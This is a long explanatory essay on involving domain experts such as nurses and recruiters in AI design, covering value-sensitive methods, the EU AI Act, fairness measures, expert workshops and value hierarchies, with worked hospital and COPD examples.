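Suppose the hospital also wants software to rank applications for nursing posts, and plans to train it on records of past hiring. The domain experts are a ward manager, who knows what the job requires, and a recruiter, who knows why the hospital turned people down. Here is what the team might write about fairness under each process:

| Question | Ethics by Design | IEEE 7000 | What a domain expert adds |
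| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the tool for? | It ranks applications for a recruiter to read, and never rejects anyone by itself. | If every hospital in the region used it, the same nurses could lose out everywhere. | The recruiter says how far down a ranked list anyone reads. |
| What does fairness mean here? | No disadvantage because of gender, race, age, religion, health or disability. | Core value: fairness. Quality: a career break doesn't count against a nurse. | The ward manager says which skills fade during a break. |
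| What must the team or tool do? | Test past hiring records for bias before training, and document corrections. | A break of under five years must not lower the rank of a nurse whose registration is current. | The ward manager judges whether five years is a sensible limit. |
| What could go wrong? | The score changes when the team alters an applicant's gender and nothing else. | Threat: the software infers a break from job dates. Control: hide the dates. | The recruiter knows what else reveals a break, such as a refresher course. |
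| How does the team check? | Ask nurses and recruiters whether the tool respects their values, and fix failures like bugs. | Compare the ranks of nurses with and without breaks, and enter the result in the Value Register. | Both experts read a sample of low-ranked applications. |

Ethics by Design lists the familiar grounds of discrimination, so they are recorded even if nobody on the team thinks of them. But it doesn't list career breaks, and a team of engineers could complete its tasks without hearing about them. Under IEEE 7000, the team would have a good chance of finding the problem if it consulted a nurse who had taken a break. The team would still need the ward manager to say when a break makes someone less able to do the job.

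Neither process determines which measure of fairness to use. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024), a team has to find the right notion of fairness for the decision at hand and then decide how much bias is acceptable. Suppose 100 nurses with a career break and 100 without one apply, and 50 of the first group and 80 of the second meet the ward's standard. If the software shortlists exactly those who meet it, it treats equally qualified nurses alike, but it shortlists 50% of the nurses with a break and 80% of the others. The ratio of these rates, 0.625, is the disparate impact ratio, a common measure of fairness. To raise it to 1 without changing the standard, the hospital would have to leave out some nurses who meet the standard or shortlist some who don't.

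The ward manager might question the standard itself. It may require experience with the hospital's current prescribing software, which takes a week to learn. If dropping that requirement allowed 20 more nurses with a break to meet the standard, and nobody else's result changed, the ratio would rise to 70/80, or 0.875. An engineer who looked only at the ratio might have adjusted the scores and kept a pointless requirement.

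### Building towards a target rating

An ethical value requirement can include a threshold for success. PADTHAI-MM, a process for designing tools for intelligence analysts, starts from such thresholds. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (*PADTHAI-MM*, 2024) based it on MAST, a scorecard that rates a tool from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on nine criteria, including sourcing, uncertainty, accuracy and relevance to the customer. The criteria come from the standards that US intelligence agencies set for analysts' own work, so the team has the profession's values in writing before anyone interviews an analyst.

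The team first talks to the people who will use the tool, decides what it should do and sets a target rating for each criterion. It then proposes features and estimates how each would score. For example, a warning about unreliable data might raise the rating on the uncertainty criterion. The team combines the features into mock-ups, and people outside the team rate them. If the ratings fall short, the team revises the design. Otherwise it builds a working prototype and has people rate that too.

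Cohen and colleagues tried this with READIT, a tool that summarises large collections of text. They designed one version to score "excellent" on every criterion and a plainer one to score "fair". In the first test, 43 people recruited online imagined they were analysts and watched a presentation of one version. Those who saw the fuller version rated it higher on eight of the nine criteria, and trusted it more, than those who saw the plainer one.

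The team then had to abandon this design, which was meant to monitor social media, because they had no suitable dataset. They built a new READIT to search fictional news reports for signs of a terrorist plot, and tested it with 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security. The fuller version again got higher average ratings on eight criteria. Cohen and colleagues call the differences in ratings statistically significant in their discussion, but when they report the results of this test, they claim significance only for trust in the tool's purpose. Analysts using the fuller version took an average of ten minutes longer to finish the task.

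The team hit its targets in both tests, except on relevance to the customer. This success is less impressive because the team had chosen the features to satisfy the scorecard and deliberately left many of them out of the comparison version. Relevance to the customer was also the criterion closest to whether the tool helps with the job, and the early conversations with users were supposed to ensure it. Cohen and colleagues accept that higher ratings and more trust don't necessarily mean better work. More trust could even be harmful if analysts don't make better decisions with the tool.

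The hospital couldn't use the same scorecard for its hiring tool, because none of its nine criteria concerns fairness. It could use the method if nurses or recruiters had written standards detailed enough to turn into ratings.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Companies that provide it must manage its risks and examine their data for possible bias. Employers who use it must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement may bring in a domain expert, but only after the provider's team has made most of its design choices.

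The Act doesn't oblige a provider to consult domain experts during design. It comes closest in a recital (part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties), under which providers choosing measures against risk should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant". Julia Li, in an essay on interdisciplinary work, suggests reading the Act as a call for collaboration between technical experts and experts in human behaviour and philosophy. Such collaboration may be in the spirit of the law, but a provider could comply without it.

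The duties are also not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

### Compliance for show

Li credits Morley, Elhalal and colleagues' *Ethics as a Service* (2021) with the objection that legal requirements don't make people from different disciplines work together, and instead push companies to work out how to present their products as morally acceptable. Morley and colleagues also note that a significant gap remains between ethical principles and the practical design of AI, despite the growing number of codes and guidelines.

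With the hiring tool, for example, the team might calculate several measures of fairness, find one that the software passes, and write it into the requirements as if they had planned to use it all along. The paperwork would be complete, but the tool would still rank nurses with a career break at the bottom of the list.

The usual reply is that outsiders can check what a company has written down. The World Economic Forum wants every step, from interpreting a value to testing for it, documented and open to scrutiny. This would catch some of the abuse, because an auditor could see whether the team set its threshold before or after running the test, and could rerun the test. Horizon Europe's grant agreements give the funder a right to make such checks.

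But an auditor mostly compares a product with its own requirements. If those requirements don't mention career breaks, an auditor who knows nothing about nursing has no reason to ask about them. So the objection seems right about rules that require only documents, but weaker against rules that also specify who must take part. A more useful record would name the domain experts the team consulted, list their objections and state what the team changed in response. An auditor could then check this with the ward manager.

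## How do experts and engineers come to understand each other?

A record of whom the team consulted doesn't show whether the experts and engineers understood each other. Suppose the ward manager says the hiring tool should favour nurses with "recent experience". She means experience on a similar ward, but the engineers write a rule that counts the months since a nurse's last job. Everyone agreed to the phrase, so nobody notices the mistake until she reads the rankings.

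*Maximizing team synergy in AI-related interdisciplinary groups* (Bisconti, Orsitto and colleagues, 2022) argues that the design frameworks value sensitive design and Ethics by Design specify what a mixed group should look into, but include no procedure for helping its members work together. Engineers may treat an ethical assessment as a formal hurdle, and social scientists may assess technology they don't understand.

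By one account, a debate about whether social robots would deceive people about being machines dragged on because philosophers and sociologists didn't realise that no existing robot could do this, and it took years to reach the more likely problem of people deceiving themselves. The example is less convincing now that software can pass for a person in a text conversation, and the philosophers may simply have raised the concern early.

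### A method for the group itself

Bisconti and colleagues propose a "second-level" method for organising the group, used alongside one of the existing frameworks for the design work. Its four phases take place in a focus group and rely on members telling stories about how people would use the system. One of their cases is software for criminal trials. Courts in many US states use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and consult its predictions when deciding whom to hold in jail before trial.

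The group starts by defining its "hypothesis space", a machine-learning term for the set of possible solutions from which a training algorithm picks one. Each discipline defines this set differently. A data scientist includes every technique that can do the task, an ethicist only those that respect the chosen values, and a lawyer only those that the law allows. The group should consider only the solutions that all three accept.

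In the trial case, the lawyer would exclude software that decides by itself who goes to jail, because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects for them. The lawyer might accept software that advises a judge, but Bisconti and colleagues point out that a judge who has seen a score will feel pressure to follow it. An ethicist might therefore accept only tools that withhold the score until the judge has written down a provisional view. There may be no design that everyone in the group accepts, in which case they have learned with little effort that they shouldn't build the tool.

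Next, the group builds a common vocabulary by mapping what each discipline means by the important terms. "Reoffending" would be a good example from the trial case, though Bisconti and colleagues don't give one. A judge may mean committing another crime, a defence lawyer may mean being convicted of one, and the engineer's data may only record arrests.

The group then writes a scenario about one concrete use of the system, because people can agree on an abstract statement while understanding it differently. The members discuss how people would use the software, what could go wrong and what good it would do. Each member then writes performance indicators, the measures on which the software would have to do well. Bisconti and colleagues think this phase could have exposed a flaw in HART, a British tool that predicts reoffending from 34 variables, including two based on postcode. The flaw is a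 kind of self-fulfilling prophecy that sociologists know well. More police in an area discover more crimes, so the recorded crime rate rises. The higher rate raises the predicted risk for people who live there and brings in still more police.

Finally, the group assesses its work by comparing the indicators. The engineer may have written "the share of correct predictions", and the defence lawyer "a defendant can find out what raised his score and challenge it". These are compatible, but the two people seem to have different tools in mind. If the group finds too many such differences, it returns to the first phase. Bisconti and colleagues don't say how many is too many. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of understanding. The lawyer may give way because she is tired, and people who understand each other can still disagree.

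The paper reports no trial of the method and leaves one to future work. Its main support is the claim that a mixed group would have caught the problems with COMPAS and HART, which is easy to say in hindsight. A sociologist might have noticed the postcode problem without going through any of the phases. Courts received COMPAS as a black box, and its makers could have wanted that for commercial reasons even if they fully understood the objections.

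### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

More direct evidence comes from *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted in the summer of 2025 of three developers at a private US university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. Their domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, whose job was to give such advice. One of the researchers joined the team for twelve weeks, observed about 71 hours of its work, read its messages and interviewed developers and experts.

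The developers wanted examples of good consultations to train and test the chatbot. They first hoped to record real ones, but learned that recording might put lecturers off or change what they said. One consultant explained that lecturers sometimes come at a vulnerable moment and need to know that asking for help won't put their careers at risk. The developers dropped the idea and staged consultations with four volunteers instead. These produced too little material, and what they did produce was full of filler words and unlike the way people type to a chatbot.

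They then built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem and the consultant typed her advice. Eighteen experts used it in their own time, for hourly pay, and produced more than 130 conversations. This worked much better, but there were still too few conversations for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and trained the chatbot on those. The team ran out of time to evaluate the synthetic conversations directly and assessed only the resulting chatbot.

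Each workaround was reasonable, but together they made the training data very different from a real consultation. A simulated lecturer has no career to lose, so the consultants had little chance to show how they treat someone who does. The simulator's replies were also repetitive. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting and looked for more interesting problems to stay engaged, which probably left dull, common problems under-represented. The same expert suggested letting people speak their answers, as they would in a real consultation.

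### Who grades the chatbot?

The team also needed criteria for a good answer. Experts didn't have time to read all the chatbot's answers, so the team planned to have a second language model grade them against these criteria. The developers drafted some criteria from advice they found online, but thought they were too generic. One developer guessed that their own criteria would rate six out of ten and that expert input could raise this to nine.

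The developers held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft criteria, compared the grading model's scores with their own opinions of the same answers, and then tried the chatbot. Some found the task confusing. They kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot, while the developers wanted to know whether the criteria described good advice. One expert said it took time to connect the criteria with her own work and that she would have liked to see them in advance.

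The experts found cases where the grading model disagreed with them and reworded the criteria to fix this. But they couldn't rerun the grading during the workshop to see whether the new wording helped, so most of their edits were small. One expert asked to make changes live and see how the scores changed. PolicyPad, a later tool for writing a model's rules, lets experts do something close to this.

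After the workshops, the team asked experts to grade some conversations by hand. This was too tedious, because the experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied and justify every score. The developers took over, believing they now knew roughly how an expert would grade. They also adjusted the grading model's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, though small changes to the instructions could still change the scores.

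Developers can learn a lot from working with experts, but they can't easily judge how much they have missed. An expert could regrade a random sample every few weeks as an easy check. How the team chose criteria is more worrying. If nearly every answer got full marks on a criterion, the technical lead suspected that the criterion wasn't important and tried another. That makes sense for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether either is safe to use. Both might protect a lecturer's confidence every time, and the team would still want to know if the next version stopped doing so.

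### Trust and ownership

The experts had various reasons for taking part. Some were curious about AI, and one wanted to be able to recommend the chatbot to lecturers as someone who knew its designers. Another called herself a sceptic and was glad that the team had included one. Pay also helped. The experts trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable giving their expertise to a company.

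The experts still worried about what would happen to the knowledge they shared. One consultant said, perhaps half-jokingly, that the developers were trying to take her job while she gave the simulator "all my tips and tricks". Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could do their whole job, but they could still object to losing control of their methods. After the team had turned the conversations into synthetic data and trained a model on it, nobody could easily trace who had contributed what.

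Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether a team will use an expert's contributions for training, testing or release. They also suggest agreements like software licences, which could restrict the material to research or to one organisation, and that experts regularly review synthetic data that imitates them. Experts might also receive authorship or a share of the rights in the system. These proposals are sensible, but a company would probably find it easier to raise experts' hourly pay than to adopt them.

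The study followed one team at one university and ended before the chatbot's release, so it can't show whether the chatbot gave lecturers good advice. The researcher who observed the team also belonged to it and led the analysis. But expert time ran short even though the team had paid experts, friendly colleagues and no obvious commercial pressure. A hospital that can barely staff its wards would probably find it even harder to free up experts' time.

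### Why strict division of labour fails

Software companies usually prefer to keep different kinds of work separate. Designers find out what users need and write a specification, and engineers build from it without needing to know how the designers arrived at it. Programmers call this separation of concerns. It works well for products like a simple to-do app, where a designer can describe every screen in advance.

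*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) explains why the usual division of work, which leaves the data and the model to engineers, breaks down for a to-do list that creates tasks from a user's emails. Someone has to decide which emails to train the software on, what counts as a task and what the software should do when it is unsure. These decisions concern the data and the model, but they also directly affect users. The engineers also can't promise in advance how the model will behave.

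The researchers interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations, and heard about failures on both sides. Engineers building video-labelling software became preoccupied with detecting guns, which hardly mattered for the product. At another company, engineers handed a designer a finished set of categories for a voice assistant, which she found meant nothing to users. An engineer elsewhere complained about designers who specified the software's behaviour in great detail without understanding how he would have to build it. One designer, who said her engineers would treat "health or elephants in the circus" alike, discovered that her company was labelling training data without any designers present, and invited herself so that she could talk to the domain experts.

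Teams that worked well together got around the division by showing each other unfinished work. Subramonyam and colleagues call this shared work "leaky abstractions". In programming, an abstraction hides the details of how something works, and a leak is normally a fault. These teams leaked details on purpose, when someone in another role needed them to make a decision. Designers showed engineers raw interview notes and videos of users struggling. Engineers showed designers raw model outputs, or annotated a sketch of the screen with what the software would be doing in the background.

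One data scientist listed the rules and assumptions behind a system's recommendations in a spreadsheet, and domain experts marked the ones they thought were wrong. Another worked with meteorologists to choose the temperatures and dew points at which a weather variable should change category. The hospital's engineers could similarly give nurses a sheet of 50 messages with the urgency score for each. A nurse could then notice that "tightness" scores lower than "pain". A specification that says "flag urgent messages" would not show her this.

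A team trying to make details easier to understand can hide a value judgement. A designer of medical software found that percentages confused users, and worked with domain experts to replace them with "high", "medium" and "low", which users preferred. But somebody had to decide where "high" begins, and that depends on how bad it is to miss a sick patient. A percentage leaves this decision to the reader. The experts should probably write down why they chose the boundaries, so that a hospital with different priorities can change them.

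Teams that share details early also need to delay decisions, because showing a nurse the model's rules does little good if nobody can change them. In one project, designers asked for software that recognised ten facial expressions. In early tests it recognised three of them poorly, so the engineers offered two others that it recognised well. Both sides could adjust because the designers hadn't yet built everything around the original ten.

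Subramonyam and colleagues don't recommend sharing everything, and a nurse doesn't need to read the code. Their evidence that sharing helps comes from people describing their own projects, and they didn't compare the finished products. Most of the interviews concern designers and engineers, who both make software. A nurse and an engineer have less in common, so I expect them to need more explanation, and the same spreadsheet may not be enough.

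Non-engineers can also train a model themselves. *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (Feng, Coppock and McDonald, 2023) describes a study in which 27 designers and user researchers tried Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that learns to sort images from examples. After practising on pictures of dogs, they designed a product that used image recognition and prepared a presentation for colleagues. Only seven had designed with AI before. Trying the tool gave them more common ground with technical colleagues and helped them identify specific risks, though they still struggled to explain some AI concepts. A nurse could do a similar exercise with invented messages in an afternoon. Such an exercise might also have helped the teaching consultants, who had to judge an automated grader they had never been able to adjust.

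### AI LEGO

Some researchers have built tools around what sociologists call a boundary object, something that people from different fields can use even though each sees it differently. A building plan is one, since the plumber and the owner can both point to the same wall. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created a website that acts as a boundary object while an AI system is still being planned.

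AI LEGO's designers first interviewed eight people who work on AI products. The interviewees said that engineers' plans were often too technical or scattered for others to follow, that teams lacked a common structure for discussing them, and that people without technical training didn't know how to look for possible harms. In AI LEGO, an engineer therefore describes the plan in blocks, one for each stage from defining the problem to collecting feedback. A colleague opens each block and answers questions about it, such as whether the measures of success are sufficient. The colleague can also invent people whom the system might affect, and a language model simulates their reactions.

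Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with six teams, each made up of an engineer, a product manager and a designer who didn't know one another. The engineer wrote three plans, based on real AI incidents with the names removed. The other two then looked for problems separately, using a different tool for each plan. They found an average of 1.9 problems with an ordinary shared document and a standard table of harms, 3.7 with the blocks and questions, and 5.6 when the simulated people were added. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool had been used to find each problem, judged the problems found with AI LEGO more likely to occur, but not significantly more severe.

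This is better evidence than most methods in this field have, because the same people used all three tools. But it only counts possible problems, and some of the increase may come from reviewers rephrasing the language model's simulated reactions. One designer said she couldn't tell which of the concerns it generated were true or important without doing her own research. Wu and colleagues say that simulated people are a starting point and can't replace real ones.

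None of the participants took part as domain experts. A nurse would presumably find problems that a product manager misses, but she might need fewer prompts, so the tool could help her more or less than it helped the participants. The tool mainly conveys engineers' knowledge to everyone else. Wu and colleagues accept that it doesn't do enough to convey other people's knowledge to engineers, which matters most when the nurse knows something the engineer doesn't.

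### A toolkit for designing chatbots together

*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) offers a toolkit of cards and large worksheets that teams building conversational agents, such as chatbots and voice assistants, can use to exchange knowledge with outside stakeholders. In each of three activities, the technical team and the stakeholders work separately and then combine their results.

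Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages. In the first activity, the engineers write down what the software could do, using metaphors where they help. Nurses and patients write short stories about using the chatbot, each involving something they care about. The two groups then match the stories to the capabilities. If a story has no match, such as one about a patient too embarrassed to describe a symptom, they discuss what to do about it. Sadek and colleagues use stories for the same reason that Friedman and colleagues ask about concrete situations.

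In the second activity, the nurses and patients identify the values behind the matches and rank them, while the engineers turn the matches into requirements. The whole group then discusses each requirement and, if anyone objects, changes it until everyone can accept it. This is gentler than the veto in the WikiProjects study, though a doctor who dislikes telling patients about second opinions could still keep objecting until the requirement meant very little.

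In the third, both groups draft conversations for the same situation and act them out. They work from standard conversation patterns, so engineers can use the drafts directly. This part seems the most promising for domain experts. A nurse who plays a patient with chest pain will notice at once if the chatbot asks for a date of birth first, although she might never think to forbid that in a list of requirements.

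Sadek and colleagues describe a test of the toolkit but report no results. They plan to run a workshop with a real team, interview the participants and turn the acted conversation into a script. An independent designer would write another script from the same brief without the toolkit, and future users would rate how well each one reflects the intended values. That is a fair comparison of the scripts, but a workshop involves more people and time than one designer working alone, so if its script were rated higher, the extra attention might be the reason. A stronger test would give another group as many people and as much time, but no toolkit.

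The toolkit also groups domain experts, users and the general public together. Patients in that group may defer to a doctor, and the team may then record the doctor's priorities as everyone's. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully dealt with power differences or conflicts between values.

### Obstacles in the organisation

Some of the difficulty comes from how the work is organised. Subramonyam and colleagues found that engineers and designers often have different managers, work in different places and face different measures of performance. Domain experts usually work for another organisation. A spreadsheet or a set of blocks helps because a nurse can comment on it between shifts, but it doesn't change whether her comments count in an engineer's performance review.

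Timing is harder to fix. One manager said it would be absurd to tell a company's researchers to stop work until somebody had found a human need for it. By the time an expert arrives, the engineers may have chosen the data and trained a model. Bisconti and colleagues' method and AI LEGO can both start before then, but only if someone with authority calls the meeting early enough. Privacy reviews can also slow research with users, which encourages engineers to start with whatever data the company already has.

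Engineers may also resent the extra work. Sadek and colleagues write that design workshops often produce material that engineers must translate before they can use it, so their own toolkit ends with requirements and conversation scripts. Their earlier research found that people who build conversational agents mostly work by their own trial and error. Three structured activities may be a lot to ask of such a team, even if the results are useful.

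A company may not want the results either. One designer who tried AI LEGO said it came from a "deficit mindset", and that because of this framing she hadn't thought about who in her organisation would want it. Wu and colleagues also admit that AI LEGO assumes engineers will act on the faults that others find. In their test, the engineers had finished before the reviewers began, so no engineer had to change a plan.

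## How does an expert's concern become a rule the system follows?

A nurse may say that patients should feel in control of their treatment, and the engineers may agree, but they still need to know how the software should respond to a particular message. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that value sensitive design works well for finding out what people value but lacks concrete mechanisms for turning those values into properties of a system.

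The team has to get people to reveal which values matter in a given setting and why (value elicitation). It also has to work out what each value means there, how it ranks against others and what behaviour it requires (value specification).

### Interviews, focus groups and scenarios

In an interview, the team asks an expert what she would find acceptable and why, and follows up on anything unexpected. She may say things she wouldn't say in front of colleagues, for example that staff on her ward ignore one of its rules. But interviews take a lot of time, and the experts never hear one another. If a nurse wants the hospital's software to reply at once and a pharmacist wants someone to check the dose first, each request seems sensible in a separate interview, and the team may not notice the conflict until much later.

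A focus group reveals such conflicts immediately because the experts discuss the subject together, and it takes less time. But a confident doctor may settle the matter before the nurse has spoken, so facilitators often have everyone write down their thoughts in silence first.

A value scenario is a short story about people living with a technology. It includes people who never use the technology and effects that take years to appear. Experts who read one may raise values that no interviewer thought to ask about. But whoever writes the story chooses the subject, so a scenario about a late reply will mostly prompt discussion of lateness. One remedy is to let participants write the scenarios themselves. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* describes a three-hour workshop in June 2024 in which people with a stake in radiology imagined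 the field in 2040.

Teams also write personas, fictional users whose habits and opinions come from what real people said. Personas help the team keep patients in mind during meetings that no patient attends, but they can't correct the team's misunderstandings as a real patient could.

Somebody still has to decide which values are expressed in the opinions and stories these methods produce. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 24 cards made to help designers think about values and harms. The values on the early cards came straight from ethical frameworks and proved too abstract, so the researchers added prompts about concrete situations. The designers they surveyed and interviewed found the toolkit clear and useful, though that doesn't show that it improved their designs.

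### The guidance-ethics workshop

A Dutch method called guidance ethics (*begeleidingsethiek*) avoids this problem by asking people about effects before it asks about values. It builds on the ideas of the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek voor AI in de zorg* (Tijink and de Jongste, 2022), a manual for healthcare organisations, explains how to run it as a four-hour workshop. The participants are care professionals, patients and their relatives, managers or policymakers, and IT staff.

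In the first phase, someone who knows both the technology and the place where people will use it explains the current situation, the problem and the proposed solution, without giving an opinion.

In the second phase, the participants list everyone the technology involves, then spend five minutes writing down its possible effects, good and bad. A moderator identifies the values behind these effects. For example, a participant who says "they'll know everything about me" is concerned about privacy, and one who can't tell whether the advice is right is concerned about trust. The group corrects the moderator's list of values and picks the three that matter most in this case, for instance by putting stickers next to them. An organisation with its own list of core values should introduce it only after the group has named its values, so that the list doesn't influence the group.

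In the third phase, small groups look for ways to act on the three values. One group considers the technology, another the surroundings (such as working rules and funding), and another people's behaviour. A worry about trust might lead to a clearer screen, a rule about who is responsible for bad advice, or training for nurses. A team that looked only for software features would miss the rule and the training.

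The manual also includes steps meant to ensure that someone acts on the results. A senior manager opens the workshop and closes it by saying what will happen next. A decision-making body, such as the board, must later discuss a list of follow-up actions, though it can reject them.

Participants in a guidance ethics workshop discuss how to use a technology well, and the moderator steers them back if they drift towards whether to use it at all. Tijink and de Jongste add that this focus doesn't make everything permissible. But a nurse who thinks the hospital shouldn't buy the software would find it hard to say so in the workshop.

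In *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (2026), Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues report running two of these workshops, with 17 and 13 participants, including patients, clinicians and developers. The workshops concerned the use of patient records to develop AI, including a tool that would help doctors judge whether a drug had caused a patient's kidney injury. One risk participants raised was that records written for treating patients lose their context when they are reused to train a model. Maris and colleagues explain that the method explores differing views without trying to reconcile them. That is reasonable when the aim is to find problems, but an engineer can't build software from two opposing views.

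*Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint that guidance ethics gives a useful broad inventory of effects but isn't specific enough about how an AI system should behave.

### Value hierarchies

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy, a tree with a value at the top, the field's norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

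The team first has to decide what it means by the value. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, patients should be able to choose who sees their data, and to change their minds. If it means that information should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the app needs rules about which data may go where. A team that chose secrecy might delete a patient's readings after a week, even though she wanted to show them to her doctor.

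A guide from IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* includes a small hierarchy for autonomy. Adapted to the hospital's software for drafting replies, it might look like this:

- Value: patient autonomy
  - Norm: help patients make their own decisions
    - Requirement: a draft about treatment lists every option the clinic offers
    - Requirement: the draft gives the main advantage and drawback of each option
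  - Norm: don't steer patients towards one option
    - Requirement: the draft recommends an option only if the patient asks for a recommendation

If the software uses a language model, the team could put these requirements into its model policy.

A team can also start with the requirements and ask what each one is for. Suppose an engineer has limited drafts to 120 words. If the purpose is to save nurses reading time, the limit serves efficiency, a value nobody has discussed, and it may make it impossible to list every option.

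IoF2020 points out that the steps down the tree aren't logical deductions. Two sensible people can derive different requirements from the same value. A nurse might object that a patient who learned this morning that he has cancer can't take in six options, and that helping him decide means giving him two today and phoning him tomorrow. An engineer is unlikely to know this, so a domain expert should help write the norms and requirements. The hierarchy records the nurse's reasoning so that others can challenge it, but it doesn't prove that she is right.

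A team can also use a hierarchy to improve something it shouldn't build. The Delft Design for Values Institute (2018) describes a discussion after a lecture on the method, in which someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage for chickens at all. A team could derive excellent requirements for a cage, and nothing in the hierarchy would give it a reason to stop.

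Ziegfeld and colleagues also argue that value hierarchies don't capture how values affect one another over time, and that teams get little practical guidance on how to obtain the norms and requirements from stakeholders.

### Advice for patients with COPD

Ziegfeld and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed their own method for these problems. They tried it on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose symptoms sometimes flare up. The patient answers 12 questions and uses sensors to measure blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. One part of the app estimates the risk of a flare-up, and another chooses the advice, which ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a healthcare professional immediately.

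As with the hospital's urgent messages, someone has to weigh two kinds of error. If the app sends people to the doctor at the slightest sign of trouble, it adds to the pressure on healthcare, but if it waits too long, patients come to harm.

The researchers began with a focus group of a GP, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. They turned the group's experiences into two personas and its dilemmas into three value scenarios. All three were about responsibility, the group's main concern.

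They then tested the scenarios in a two-hour pilot workshop with three people from their own institute. For each scenario, the facilitator asked how the app should behave and why. One participant said that "a COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". The group also discussed whether the app should recommend more visits for a smoker with worse symptoms than for a non-smoker who looks after himself. One participant thought people would hide their smoking if they felt judged, and that the app shouldn't discriminate by lifestyle. Another replied that if the app ignored smoking, it would relieve symptoms without dealing with their cause.

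The researchers found ten values in these discussions: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The participants had a list of common healthcare values from the guidance-ethics manual, but still found it hard to name values themselves. The facilitator often suggested a name and checked it with them where possible, and the researchers classified the rest afterwards. The result therefore depends a good deal on the researchers' interpretation. Ziegfeld et al. present the ten values only to illustrate the method, which seems right because the participants were three colleagues.

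### From values to things an app can measure

To save time, the researchers developed only three of the values: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They broke each into "contributors", measurable things that raise or lower it. Pain and stress, for example, lower well-being. Contributors also affect one another. Pain, for instance, can disturb sleep and increase stress. Some contributors belong to more than one value, such as social support, which helps both a patient's well-being and their ability to act on their own decisions.

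The researchers took the contributors from the literature because they reasoned that experts know which values matter in practice and how they conflict, but are less familiar with the validated tools for measuring them. The resulting list was broader than what the experts might have thought of, but it included pain and left out shortness of breath.

The experts in the next workshop, a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD, corrected this. They explained that pain usually matters less in COPD, whereas shortness of breath is a frequent symptom. They wrote shortness of breath on a blank card, and it became one of their three most important contributors. This is the study's clearest example of experts knowing something the researchers had missed. Ziegfeld and colleagues now recommend that experts review the contributors before a workshop.

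Nobody had prepared a scale for shortness of breath, so the group used the one for urgency. The participants said the labels fitted. But an urgency score already includes an opinion about how soon the patient needs help, which is what the workshop was supposed to work out.

### The gameboard

The researchers simplified the app's advice to three kinds: care at home without medication, self-treatment with medication, and contacting a healthcare professional today. The participants then had two and a half hours to decide when each was acceptable.

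Each participant chose the contributors that seemed relevant and picked a personal top three. The group then agreed on a shared top three and placed those cards along an arrow on a gameboard, with the most important at the top. The gaps between the cards showed how much more important one contributor was than another, a rough numerical weighting.

Each contributor had a paper strip with levels from 1 to 5. The participants put coloured poker chips on the levels to show which advice they would accept, with green for care at home, yellow for medication and red for contacting a professional. They could put more than one colour on a level. They then discussed whether a combination of contributors would change their answers, and whether any exceptional situations should have different limits.

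They agreed that when contributors pointed to different advice, the app should follow the strictest. They wanted to prevent illness and be "on the safe side".

This rule is easy to write down. Number the three kinds of advice 1, 2 and 3, from mildest to strictest. Let *x*₁ be the patient's level on the first contributor and *a*₁(*x*₁) the advice that the participants matched to that level, and similarly for the others. The app's advice *A* is then

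*A* = max(*a*₁(*x*₁), *a*₂(*x*₂), *a*₃(*x*₃)).

If a level has chips of two colours on it, the team must choose one colour for the formula to work. Choosing between the milder and the stricter is another value judgement.

The thresholds in this table are invented to show how the rule works and aren't the participants' own. Level 5 is the worst on each scale. Therapy adherence is how well the patient keeps to the treatment.

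| Contributor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortness of breath | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Therapy adherence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lifestyle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose one patient is at level 3 on all three measures. His advice is max(2, 2, 1) = 2, so the app recommends taking medication at home. A second patient breathes easily and takes her medicines, but smokes heavily and never exercises. Her levels are 1, 1 and 4, so her advice is max(1, 1, 3) = 3, and the app recommends contacting a professional today.

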